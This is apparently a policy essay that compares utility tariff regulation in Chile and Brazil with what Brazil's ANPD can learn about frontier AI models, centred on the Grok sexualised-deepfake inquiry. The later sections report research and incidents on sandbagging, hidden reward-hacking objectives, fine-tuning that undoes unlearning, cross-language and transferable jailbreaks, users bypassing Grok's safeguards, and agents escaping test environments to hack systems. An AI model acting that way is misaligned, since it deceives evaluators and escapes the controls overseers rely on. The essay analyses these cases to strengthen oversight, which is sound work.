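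In its simplest form, the formula is p = c + K / (Q × R), where p is the price per unit, c is the running cost per unit, K is the cost of building the whole network today, and Q is the number of units sold each year. R converts a yearly income over the life of the network into a single present value. Suppose c is 4 pesos, the network costs 900 million pesos, and customers buy 10 million units a year. With a 10 percent return over 23 years, R is about 9, so the price is about 4 + 900 / (10 × 9) = 14 pesos.

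Each of these numbers is open to argument. If the company persuades the regulator that customers will buy only 9 million units, the price rises to 15.1 pesos. If customers then buy 10 million, the company collects about 11 million pesos a year too much. It also gains if the regulator overestimates K or c, or underestimates how long the equipment will last. The regulator has to ask the company for most of these numbers, since no one else has run a network in that city. Bustos and Galetovic conclude that the benchmark became, in practice, the real company minus its most obvious inefficiencies. The laws had no procedure for forcing companies to hand over good information, because the drafters had assumed that the regulator would not need it.

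Engineers working on the same city could still reach very different answers. In one comparison for Chilectra, the distributor in Santiago, the regulator's model network had about 17,000 transformers and the company's had about 10,000, both well below the 22,000 in the real network. At least on this item, then, the company's study was not simply an inflated copy of the regulator's.

The reviews benefited customers, and the owners did even better. Reviews cut Chilectra's distribution charge by 18 percent in 1992, 5 percent in 1996 and 18 percent in 2000. The company sold 1.4 gigawatt-hours per worker in 1987 and 14.1 in 2003. But its return on equity averaged 32 percent a year between 1996 and 1998, well above what a company with a safe local monopoly needs to attract investors. Bustos and Galetovic attribute the efficiency gains mainly to the fixed period of four or five years between reviews,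 during which a company keeps whatever it saves. The imaginary company helped pass some of those savings on to customers at the next review.

### A telephone review, step by step

In telephony, Chile's telecommunications office, Subtel, sets the terms of a tariff study, which the company itself carries out. The company designs an efficient version of itself and proposes tariffs. Two ministries then have 120 days to object and make a counter-proposal. The company can accept the changes or insist on its own figures, with an opinion from a commission of three experts, one named by the company, one by Subtel, and the third by agreement between them. The ministries make the final decision.

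ITU's *La Regulación Tarifaria del Mercado de Telecomunicaciones Chileno* (2005), a presentation by an adviser to Subtel, reports what happened to mobile access charges, which one operator pays another for completing a call on its network. The peak charge fell from 120.3 pesos a minute to 86.7 pesos under the tariff set for 2004 to 2009, so operators earned 28 percent less from each incoming peak minute. The off-peak charge fell from 84.2 to 65.1 pesos, and a new night rate was set at half the peak price. That a single decision cut charges this much suggests that the better-informed side does not always win.

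Many disputes concerned the design of the tariff as much as its level. In *Consultas a la Comisión Pericial*, the Spanish-owned telephone company Telefónica CTC defended its proposal to divide the country into 20 tariff areas for the basic line service. The ministries had grouped places by similar cost alone. Telefónica CTC objected that competitors were taking its best customers, and that badly drawn areas would leave even an efficient company unable to cover its costs. That could be true, but a dominant company that wanted to lower its prices only where it had rivals would be expected to make the same argument.

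Subtel could have learned more by checking old forecasts. The law bases every review on a hypothetical company built from nothing, although most of the operators have been through several reviews. Calvo Asencio, who took part in the 2018 review for the economy ministry, asks in *Revisión del Procedimiento de Fijación Tarifaria de Telecomunicaciones en Chile* (2023) whether Subtel ever compares what operators predicted five years earlier with what they then did. She treats tariff setting as a repeated game. A company can exaggerate its investment plans once at little risk, but a regulator that keeps records can discount its next forecast. The cost of taking part also favours large operators, since a small one may be unable to pay for studies and experts and must then accept a tariff that others argued over.

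### From splitting the difference to picking a side

For almost 40 years, Chile set electricity tariffs using two rival cost studies. The regulator, the Comisión Nacional de Energía (CNE), commissioned one and the companies the other. The tariff was a weighted average of the two, with two thirds of the weight on the regulator's study and one third on the companies'.

With weights like these, companies gain by exaggerating their costs. If the regulator's study puts the efficient cost at 90 and the companies' study puts it at 130, the weighted result is 103.3. If the companies had claimed 160, it would have been 113.3, so every extra 3 in their study raises the result by 1. A regulator that expected this could cancel the increase by lowering its own figure from 90 to 75. Both sides then have a reason to move away from their honest estimates, and the average is not a reliable measure of what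 the service costs. The energy ministry concluded in 2019 that the procedure made the information asymmetry worse.

The reform of that year replaced the two studies with one, which the CNE pays for. A committee of company and government representatives supervises the consultant. If a company still disagrees with the CNE's report, it can go to a panel of experts, which must choose one side's final value for each category of cost and may not pick a figure in between. Suppose the CNE proposes 95, the company claims 130 and the experts think 105 is right. They will probably choose 95, and the company would have done better to ask for 110. The law also replaced the fixed return of 10 percent before tax with a calculated one of between 6 and 8 percent after tax.

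The first review under the new rules went badly. According to CNE (2025), a set of answers to the investigative news site CIPER, the consultant won a 100-day contract in August 2020. The committee met 33 times and went through six versions of the study before approving it in May 2022, with the three representatives of the largest distributors voting against. The CNE then received about 900 comments, and its own report that December led to about 120 disputes before the panel. Tariffs for the period that began in November 2020 took effect in June 2024 and, on average, differed only marginally from the old ones in real terms.

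The CNE blames the new procedure and the increase from 6 to 12 model companies more than the efficient-company method itself. That is a fair point about the first attempt, but the second has been slow too. In January 2026 the CNE was still issuing a preliminary report for a period that had started in November 2024 (CNE, 2026). Picking a side removes the reward for an extreme final claim, but the parties can still gain by contesting every earlier step. In March 2026 a government committee of experts proposed further changes to the efficient-company system and left them to the next administration (Strategic Energy, 2026).

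### Comparing companies with one another

A regulator that oversees many companies can judge each one's costs by comparing them with the others'. If it sets each company's tariff at the average cost of the others, a company cannot raise its own price by reporting higher costs. Each company profits by keeping its costs below the average, and as they all try to do so, the average falls. Gómez-Lobo points out that the regulator never needs to know the lowest possible cost. But if every company is wasteful, the average cost will be inflated too.

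Real companies work in different conditions, so the comparison has to allow for them. Britain's water regulator used statistical models to predict a company's costs from things it could not control, such as the number of customers, and treated the difference between actual and predicted costs as a sign of good or bad management. One model, based on 28 observations, used the volume of water and the height to which companies had to pump it to explain 99 percent of the variation in energy spending, but the model for the other costs of distributing water explained 12 percent. Most of the variation that the second model left unexplained could have come from bad management, hilly ground or old pipes, and the regulator left it to companies that scored badly to show why the score was wrong.

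ANEEL has more than fifty distributors to compare. In its first two rounds of reviews, starting in 2003, it used a reference company much like Chile's. Since 2011 it has compared the distributors' actual operating costs, and it now uses data envelopment analysis. For each distributor, ANEEL uses this method to look for a mixture of other distributors that delivers at least as much for less money.

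For example, a distributor with 1 million customers and 20,000 kilometres of line might spend R$400 million a year. A second might serve the same number of customers with 10,000 kilometres of line for R$240 million, and a third with 30,000 kilometres for R$400 million. Averaging the second and third gives a hypothetical company with 1 million customers, 20,000 kilometres of line and costs of R$320 million. That is 80 percent of what the first distributor spends, so the first distributor scores 80 percent. ANEEL uses such scores to set the operating costs it will allow in the tariff, and phases in the reduction over several years.

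A distributor can improve its score without improving its work. It can record maintenance as investment, which removes the cost from the comparison and adds it to the assets on which the distributor earns a return through the tariff. It can lobby, sometimes with good reason, for the comparison to include a variable that raises its score, such as rainfall or tree cover. Or it can dismiss repair crews, which saves money but slows repairs after a storm. Since 2015 ANEEL has counted hours of interruption in the comparison, partly to discourage such cuts.

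Companies are also less useful as checks on each other when they share an owner, and Enel, Spain's Iberdrola and China's State Grid each control several Brazilian distributors. Argentina's regulator had only the two halves of the old telephone monopoly to compare. Galal and Nauriyal note that this gave it a second set of figures, but comparing two companies reveals little about what a third might have done better.

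### Counting outages and failed calls

A regulator that pushes a company to cut costs also has to monitor quality, because the company can most easily spend less by providing less. Quality is also easier to observe than cost. For electricity, the usual measure is the total number of hours that customers spent without power in a year, divided by the number of customers. If 100 of 1,000 customers lose power for five hours, the result is half an hour per customer. ISCI, a Chilean engineering research institute, cites national targets of less than four hours a year by 2035 and one hour by 2050.

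An average outage time of half an hour may hide a street that loses power every week, so Chile and Brazil also set limits for individual customers. Most of the raw data come from the distributor's own records. Brazil's indicators exclude interruptions of less than three minutes and some emergencies. Excluding emergencies is reasonable because no company can keep every line standing in a hurricane. But it gives a distributor an incentive to classify a long outage as an emergency, and the yearly figure can improve while the company handles storms badly.

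In Chile, the imaginary company used to set prices must also meet quality standards. The CNE's engineers design a network for each type of area, check whether it would meet the outage limits, and add equipment if it would not. The distributors' association, Empresas Eléctricas A.G. (2025), complained that the model for 2020 to 2024 left out part of the investment needed to meet the standards. The CNE replied that the tariff covered all efficient costs. If the association is right, customers are paying for a network that cannot deliver the quality the law requires. The association would benefit from a more expensive model, and an outsider cannot tell who is right without an independent check of the design.

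The figures that Anatel published after its 2012 sales ban came from mobile operators' equipment, which counts how many call attempts reach the network and how many calls drop. Monthly statewide averages can hide one mast that is overloaded at six in the evening. A call attempted from a phone with no signal may not be counted as a failure, because the attempt never reaches the network. Customer complaints reveal some problems that the counters miss, though they also rise and fall with publicity. For fixed broadband, Anatel started a programme in 2012 that put measuring devices in volunteers' homes, so it no longer had to rely on the operators' speed figures.

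### Invoices from head office

Foreign ownership made costs harder to check. When a distributor in São Paulo pays its European parent for management advice or software, the invoice is in Brazil but the evidence of the parent's costs is at head office. The group can set the prices its companies charge each other, called transfer prices, almost as it likes.

A distributor with R$1 billion in revenue might pay its parent a management fee of 3 percent, or R$30 million, for advice that costs the parent R$5 million to provide. The local accounts would record the whole fee as an expense, although R$25 million of it is profit moved abroad, so the company would look less profitable to the regulator than it is. If the tariff followed the company's reported costs, customers would pay the whole fee.

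Regulators have little chance of auditing a parent company's head office abroad, so they looked for ways to do without the parent's books. Since 2002, Brazilian law has let ANEEL, the electricity regulator, examine contracts between a distributor and its owners or sister companies, before and after they are signed, and forbid them if necessary. The distributor must then show that the price is reasonable. Chile's 2019 law subjects electricity distributors to the company-law rules on dealings between related parties, which require market terms.

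Brazil went further with the largest expense, electricity itself. Distributors could once buy part of their power from generators in the same group and pass the cost on to customers. A 2004 reform made them buy through public auctions. A generator owned by the distributor's parent can still bid, but it has to beat the other bidders, and the auction establishes a price more convincingly than any inspection of accounts could have.

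The efficient-company and benchmarking methods deal with management fees indirectly. Chile's imaginary company has a manager on an efficient salary and no parent in Madrid, so any fee the real company pays its parent comes out of the owners' return. In ANEEL's comparison, a distributor that pays a large fee looks inefficient. Both methods can miss fees, however. If most of the distributors in ANEEL's comparison belong to foreign groups and pay similar fees, the fees become part of the normal cost. And when Chilean engineers ask a real company what it spends on administration, the figure it gives may include the fee.

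All these solutions depend on an outside price or another company to compare with. Legal advice and transformers have market prices, but a group's own software or operating know-how may not. The agency must then either accept an invoice it cannot check or leave the payment out of the tariff.

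## What a national regulator can find out about a frontier model

A Brazilian official who wants to check a frontier model starts with a website and some documents in English. How much more the official can learn depends on how much access the developer allows or a law requires. A telephone or electricity agency, by contrast, could ask the local company for its invoices and send an engineer to inspect the wires.

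*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) divides access into what an evaluator may do with the model, what the developer explains about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. Too little of any one can limit what the evaluator learns. An agency that had a model's weights for two days, with no explanation of how the developer trained it, might learn less than one that spent three months using the publicly available service.

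### What developers publish

Most large developers release each major model with a document, often called a system card, that describes the tests they ran, some of the results and the safeguards they added. A regulator can learn from it which risks the developer looked for, and can hold the developer to its statements. But the developer chose the tests and which results to publish, and the regulator can't tell from the document what was left out.

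A regulator can more easily spot information missing from a company's documents. *Serviços de IA generativa* (2026), a discussion paper from a technology centre at the Brazilian university FGV, compares the documents of the main generative AI services with basic duties under the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. No service met all the criteria. However, the completeness of a company's documents doesn't show whether it handles data properly.

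Written assurances also go out of date. In 2024 the ANPD opened an inquiry into how X used people's posts to train the chatbot Grok. X told the agency that its safety team considered the general risks minimal, and it described safeguards that covered only text. By January 2026 Grok could also edit photographs, and users were asking it to undress people.

In August 2026 Brazil's electoral court received a compliance plan for X and Grok. X (2026) promised to give the court enough objective information to verify compliance. According to the plan, the controls reflect the operators' own technical choices. The court can compare the plan with what the public service does, but it has to trust the company about anything it can't observe there.

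### Testing from outside

In black-box testing, an official judges a model only by its answers. The official opens an account or pays for API access, sends prompts, and counts how many answers break a rule. Anyone who accepts the terms of use can do this, so every regulator already has this level of access.

A single harmful answer disproves a company's claim that its model never gives one, but showing that a model is safe is much harder. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. An official who sends 300 prompts and sees no failure can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the model fails less than about once in 100 prompts. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the official would need about 3 million clean answers. Even that rate would mean some 215 failures a day at ChatGPT's volume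 of messages in Brazil.

This calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. Someone who wants to misuse a model keeps rewording a request until one version works, rather than sending random prompts.

The tester can't see which part of the service produced an answer. A refusal may come from the model's training, from a separate filter, or from hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. The developer can change any of these overnight, and may use different filters for the free app, the paid app and the API. The regulator may therefore find a failure without knowing what to order the company to fix.

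A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train several models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. A second team tried to identify which ones were underperforming. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Because the first team built this behaviour in, the experiment shows that such methods can be fooled, but not how often commercial models deliberately underperform.

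### Brazil investigates Grok

Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of women and children, and the results appeared publicly on X. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show minors.

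The ANPD tested Grok between 9 and 16 January 2026, using free versions at two web addresses, and described the results in a technical note of 20 January (ANPD, 2026). Its staff first asked for nude images of a particular person without supplying a photograph. Grok made the images but blurred them and blocked the download. It refused to remove the blur, and refused a similar request about fictional people. When staff then uploaded photographs of a colleague, Grok replaced the colleague's clothes and put the colleague in an intimate, sexualised setting.

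On the same day the ANPD, federal prosecutors (the MPF) and the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) sent X's Brazilian company a joint recommendation. The company had until 27 January to confirm that it had carried out the first of five demands and to give a timetable for the others. MPF, Senacon and ANPD asked it to:

- stop Grok immediately from making sexualised images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their permission, in every version and payment plan;
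- set up procedures within 30 days to find and remove such material already on X;
- enforce X's own rules against it, suspend the accounts responsible, and report every month from the end of February;
- give people a working way to complain about fake images of themselves;
- write an impact report on the editing of real people's photographs, including the initial risk, the safeguards and the risk that remained.

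Brazilian law had generally protected platforms from liability for what users post unless they ignored a court order. The three authorities argued that this protection did not apply because Grok makes the image together with the user, making X a co-author.

X's Brazilian company had already told the justice ministry on 19 January that the Grok account was subject to the same rules as any other account. In its reply of 27 January, the company said that xAI operated Grok and that it had no technical or legal means to intervene. It had made a similar argument in 2024, before the Supreme Court blocked X. But it also said that on 20 January X had introduced a worldwide block on making such images of real people. It reported removing 5,300 posts and suspending 730 accounts, and said users got round safeguards with prompts that looked harmless.

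On 11 February the authorities found these measures insufficient. X had supplied no evidence, technical documentation or monitoring mechanism to show that they worked, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). The authorities' own preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still producing the material. This time the ANPD and Senacon ordered X to stop the images immediately and submit detailed proof within five business days. The MPF required monthly reports with figures on removed posts and suspended accounts. The authorities said they might fine X or go to court if it did not obey.

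In June 2026, *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) reported that an investigation had found Grok still making and hosting pornographic fakes of celebrities and politicians. One of the May decrees that widened the ANPD's powers had prohibited using AI to create or alter intimate images of other people. When the agency began checking AI services in August, it left Grok out because its inquiry into Grok was still open. On 23 November, the US states of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, another Musk company, for offering the tool. According to C-Level Folha's *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (2026), the company responded that users had broken its terms of service.

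### What the tests of Grok proved

ANPD staff used a few free accounts and a colleague's photographs to establish that a public version of Grok would sexualise a picture of a real adult despite the safeguards. This contradicted X's written assurance and gave the authorities grounds to act. Journalists could do the same, and six Reuters reporters who uploaded photographs of themselves in mid and late January got sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts, according to Dias.

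The ANPD could not establish how often this happened. Its note does not give the number of attempts or identify which of the two web addresses produced the altered photographs. It cites a press estimate of one sexualised image a minute over 24 hours, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million images works out at about 190 a minute. The two estimates may cover different days or use different definitions, and only the company has the logs that would show the actual number. Without that number, the ANPD cannot calculate what share of the images X removed when it took down 5,300 posts. If those posts contained the same kind of images that the Center counted, X removed less than 0.2 percent of them.

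The agency also did not run its own tests of the most serious allegation, which concerned sexualised images of children. Its staff used no pictures of children, real or synthetic, and creating a sexualised image of a child can be a crime in Brazil even when the image is fake. For this kind of harm, a regulator has to rely on material that others have posted or on the developer's records.

The tests also could not show why the safeguards had failed. The agency inferred a structural fault in how the company managed personal data, which is plausible because the failures were so widespread. But an outsider would have seen much the same result if X had never built a filter, if the filter had a bug, or if someone had decided to loosen it. The January tests ended before X introduced the block that it said began on 20 January, so the authorities had to test again in February. They will have to repeat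 the tests whenever the company announces another repair.

The case was unusually easy to investigate because many of the requests and results were public posts, which researchers could count. *Relatório Flash*, a translation published by the Brazilian consumer group Idec, lists "remove", "bikini" and "clothes" among the most common words in the prompts. Researchers could not have done the same for harmful advice given in private chats.

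### When the developer arranges deeper access

A developer can give an evaluator a version of the model without safety filters, show the evaluator the model's hidden reasoning, let the evaluator train the model further, or provide the weights. Each of these helps the evaluator tell whether the model cannot do something or just refuses to.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) examines methods that developers use to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and reports that evaluators could undo leading methods with 16 or fewer steps of further training. An official who only asked the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone when it was still there.

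In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score its answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate how much the extra access helped, and the teams also differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a clean prompt-only test as proof that a model has no hidden aim.

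The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release under voluntary agreements, and developers have also given a few private evaluators access. The developer can set the conditions and deadline for this testing. It has good reasons to be careful, since stolen weights would be valuable and dangerous, but it also benefits if the evaluator runs out of time before finding a problem. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, has no general AI law that would entitle it to the same access.

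A regulator can find out more about open-weight models than closed ones. A university in Campinas, for example, can download a Chinese model's weights, remove its safeguards and study its internal activity without anyone's permission. This gives an importing country nearly the best technical access possible, although it still lacks the training data and the record of the developer's findings before release. It cannot examine the most capable closed models this way.

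### Internal records and staff

An evaluator who has the weights may still not find out what the company knew. To learn that, a regulator needs internal records and interviews with the people who wrote them. In the Grok case, useful records would include any tests of the image editor before launch, the number of requests it refused, and when engineers changed the filters. Interviews could reveal why the company launched a feature that its own rules made risky.

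Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, lets the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, audit how companies process personal data, but the ANPD cannot easily search an office in California. A developer's own staff can see its internal records, and an invited reviewer can sometimes see some of them. In 2025 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit evaluation group, review the company's report on whether its models might sabotage its work, and METR published its own assessment. Such a reviewer can challenge the company's reasoning as well as its results, but usually depends on the company to find the right documents.

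Courts can compel more disclosure. If the Oregon and Virginia cases proceed, the states can demand documents and question employees under oath, and some of that evidence may become public. Brazil could also try using a US law that lets federal courts order people in the United States to produce evidence for proceedings abroad. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the law could cover a European Commission competition case, but that judges were free to refuse such requests. A Brazilian agency would need to hire American lawyers, know roughly which documents to request, and wait for the court's decision.

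### What European and Californian law requires

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

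Developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice give the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk. They also report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They have to publish a summary of the model report only if doing so helps reduce systemic risk.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, with stricter duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to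 the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

| Information | Who receives it | What a Brazilian official can read |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of the data used in training | The public | The whole summary |
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities in the EU, on request | Nothing by right |
| EU model reports under the code | The AI Office | A summary, if the developer publishes one |
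| EU reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU | Nothing by right |
| Californian safety frameworks and model reports | The public | The published text, with any redactions |
| Californian incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| Californian summaries of risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services | Nothing by right |

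A Brazilian official can read most of what developers say about their methods, but little about what went wrong. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. The state also lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify these cuts. The EU may share confidential material with a foreign regulator only under an agreement to protect it.

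The public documents are still useful. If a company tells Californians that it tests every model for help with cyberattacks, the ANPD can ask whether it ran those tests on the version it sells in Brazil. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million in California for a false or misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, so it has some reason to write carefully. But a developer that used less computing power than California's threshold may publish nothing under SB 53, even if its model is popular in Brazil.

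### Models that are not yet on sale

Developers often use new models inside the company before selling them. An official can't open an account for such a model, no local bank or hospital is using it and keeping records that an agency could inspect, and the developer may not have told anyone it exists. The model could still cause harm in Brazil before anyone there has used it, for example if an AI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked a Brazilian computer.

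This possibility led the Commission to inquire into Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked them how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

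A regulator with a market as large as the EU's can put detailed questions to these companies, and the Commission can fine them for false answers to a formal request. But the public record does not show that the Commission discovered the incidents on its own; the companies had disclosed them. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's strongest powers may start only when a model reaches the market, which would be too late for an accident inside a laboratory.

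Brazil is in a weaker position. It can read a developer's disclosure and write to the company, but developers don't have to report routinely to any Brazilian office on what their internal models do. Californian officials receive summaries of the risks from such models, but the developers write those summaries themselves. None of these arrangements lets an importing country find out about a model its developer has decided not to mention.

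### Company accounts for AI

Regulatory accounts worked because the agency decided which figures a company had to report and under which headings. A regulator could similarly ask AI developers to report a standard set of information about test results, safeguards and incidents.

In August 2026, Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, prepared the same questions about preventing fake intimate images for the providers of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. The companies had ten working days to answer, preferably with a yes or no and a short reason. The ANPD publishes the answers, except for passages that a company justifies keeping confidential. The agency's list gave a Brazilian company number for Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Perplexity.

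The questionnaire gives the agency a record to check against later behaviour, much as a tariff office can compare old forecasts with what companies then did. But an answer of "yes, we have a filter" comes without supporting evidence, like an account entry without an invoice. AI test results also lack the settled units of electricity accounts, such as reais and kilometres of line. Two developers can each report that their model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests, although one used crude prompts and the other hired experts to break its safeguards. To make the figures comparable, the regulator would have to specify the prompts and the grading as well as the measure to be reported. Developers would then know the prompts in advance and could train their models on them.

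Regulators also have little time to examine each model. A Chilean tariff lasts four or five years, so the regulator can spend a year disputing the accounts. In 2025, OpenAI alone released a notable model every 19 days on average. If an agency took a year to review a model, the company would often have replaced it before the review ended.

### Comparing developers

A regulator can send every major model the same prompts and compare the answers without knowing how the developers' safeguards work or what they cost. This is easier than comparing electricity distributors, where the regulator has to allow for differences in terrain and the age of the cables.

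Comparing a model with its competitors also gives a regulator good evidence of which safeguards are possible. Dias quotes the legal scholar Yasmin Curzi, who says that rival image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney already had basic protections, such as filters and watermarks, that Grok lacked. If several competitors block a kind of image, a company will struggle to argue that blocking it is technically impossible.

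The comparison is much less useful for identifying a safe level. ANEEL has dozens of distributors to compare, while the ANPD's questionnaire covered seven AI assistants from seven companies. If six of them fail a test 20 percent of the time and the seventh fails 10 percent of the time, the seventh is the best but may still be dangerous. Developers also use similar methods and may miss the same problems. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) found that text designed to break the safeguards of open models also worked on some closed ones.

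The strongest model may also be able to do things that no other model can. If only one company has a model that can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, a regulator cannot use rivals' good results to judge whether that model's safeguards are strong enough.

### Counting harm

Measuring outcomes looks attractive because an agency can judge a service without understanding how it works. Electricity regulators, for example, count hours without power. An AI regulator could count fraud cases, fake images, dangerous medical answers and security breaches.

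Many AI harms leave no routine record, unlike power cuts, which customers notice and the distributor's system records. If a chatbot gave a seriously harmful answer once in every 10 million messages, it would give about 21 such answers a day at ChatGPT's rate of use in Brazil. A person who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad, and a doctor who treats the person may never hear about the chatbot. Only the developer has a record of the conversation, if it kept one.

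Complaints can still point to a serious problem, as they did with Grok. In November 2026 the ANPD, the justice ministry and the federal police were checking AI platforms' safeguards as reports of child sexual exploitation rose, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026). But reports can rise because there is more abuse, because people report a larger share of it, or both. Investigators often can't tell which model made an image, especially if someone ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

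Measuring outcomes also fails for the rarest and worst harms. A regulator can improve a limit on power cuts after a bad year, but it cannot wait for several successful biological attacks to estimate how often a model contributes to one. Near misses would provide earlier evidence, but they appear mostly in developers' tests and logs, and developers have little reason to publish how many they find.

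### Tests in Portuguese

A country like Brazil can produce some evidence that developers and foreign regulators may not have. Safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into other languages, gave them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back into English. Attackers who could try any of four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Guarani, succeeded with 79 percent of the requests. The figure was about 11 percent for a group of widely used languages. GPT-4 is an old model and the study did not include Portuguese. But some Brazilians speak varieties of Guarani, and a foreign developer has little commercial reason to test safeguards in them.

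Public institutions have started to fill this gap. In 2025 a joint exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili but not Portuguese.

An answer can be in perfect Portuguese and still be wrong for Brazil, so translation is only part of the work. For example, voting is voluntary in the United States but compulsory for most Brazilian adults. Someone in Recife with a fever and aching joints may have dengue, and doctors warn dengue patients not to take aspirin because it increases the risk of bleeding. A chatbot that treats the illness as flu could give dangerous advice that an American evaluator might not notice.

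Suppose Brazilian nurses write 500 questions in the words their patients use, and two doctors grade each answer. If 20 answers are dangerous, the failure rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence range of roughly 2.6 to 6.1 percent. If the next version gives 10 dangerous answers, the drop could still be due to chance by the usual statistical standard, and the testers would need more questions before concluding that the model had improved. They should also keep most of the questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

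The agency would need no help from the developer, and it could run the same questions through a hospital's own system, with the instructions and documents the hospital has added. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reports that the ANPD is setting up an AI centre to build its technical capacity. Testing models on local questions would suit such a centre. But it would learn little from those questions about whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a power station, because those abilities don't depend much on Portuguese and testing them properly takes specialists and deeper access.

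## Staff, money and technical skill

A few ANPD employees tested Grok in about a week. Testing every important model and acting on the results would take far more people, and some of them would need skills that few civil servants have.

### What each task needs

| Task | People | Equipment and money |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and reading filings | Case officers, and an engineer who can judge whether a test result supports the company's claim | A secure document system that lets staff compare filings over time |
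| Testing models | Machine-learning engineers, security specialists, a statistician, and experts such as doctors to grade answers | Paid access to models, testing software, and powerful processors for running open-weight models |
| Investigating | Investigators, forensic analysts and lawyers | Tools for copying and preserving digital evidence |
| Litigating | Lawyers, with engineers to explain the evidence to a judge | Money for outside lawyers, especially abroad |
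| Writing rules | Lawyers, economists and engineers | Mostly staff time, much of it spent answering comments |

Agencies tend to underestimate routine work. The ANPD received 1,471 reports of security incidents between 2021 and late 2025, according to *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, a presentation by the agency's president at the time (Ortunho Junior, 2025). Agencies that write rules may also have to explain why they rejected outside suggestions. In 2003 federal prosecutors told Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator, to revise its plan for service quality because it had rejected most such suggestions without publishing its reasons.

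*State capacity and institutional change* (Melo, Gaetani and Pereira 2005), a study of Anatel's first years, argues that an agency without highly trained staff should choose simpler rules, since a complex rule applied badly can do more damage. The same applies to AI. Any official with a browser can check whether a chatbot has a working complaints form, but enforcing a rule that a model must not give "significant" help to hackers requires someone who can measure that help and defend the measurement in court.

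### How Anatel got its staff

Most of Anatel's first 343 employees came from Telebrás, the state telephone company that the government was about to sell. They already knew the industry and its networks, so they could start work at once, but many would be regulating firms that had once employed them.

By September 2004 Anatel had 1,234 employees. Of these, 269 came from Telebrás, 210 were career civil servants from the communications ministry, 47 came from other public bodies and 85 were political or other untenured appointees. The other 623, about half, were on temporary contracts. A law had created a permanent career for regulators, but the Workers' Party challenged it in the Supreme Court, which struck it down. Melo and colleagues describe Anatel's staff as highly skilled and say the agency chose its temporary employees carefully. But they object that people without secure jobs have less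 reason to be neutral, since they may soon need work from a company they regulate.

At first, Anatel was also short of economists to set price caps and lawyers to defend them, since most of its staff were engineers. It added both over time. Pay was very competitive at the beginning, but inflation eroded it.

Brazil's Congress created permanent specialist careers for the country's regulatory agencies in May 2004. Chile relied more on consultants. Its energy regulator, for example, hired a firm to carry out the 2020 tariff study. Consultants can supply skills quickly, but they take much of the knowledge with them when the contract ends, and the agency still needs someone who can judge their work.

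### Charging the companies

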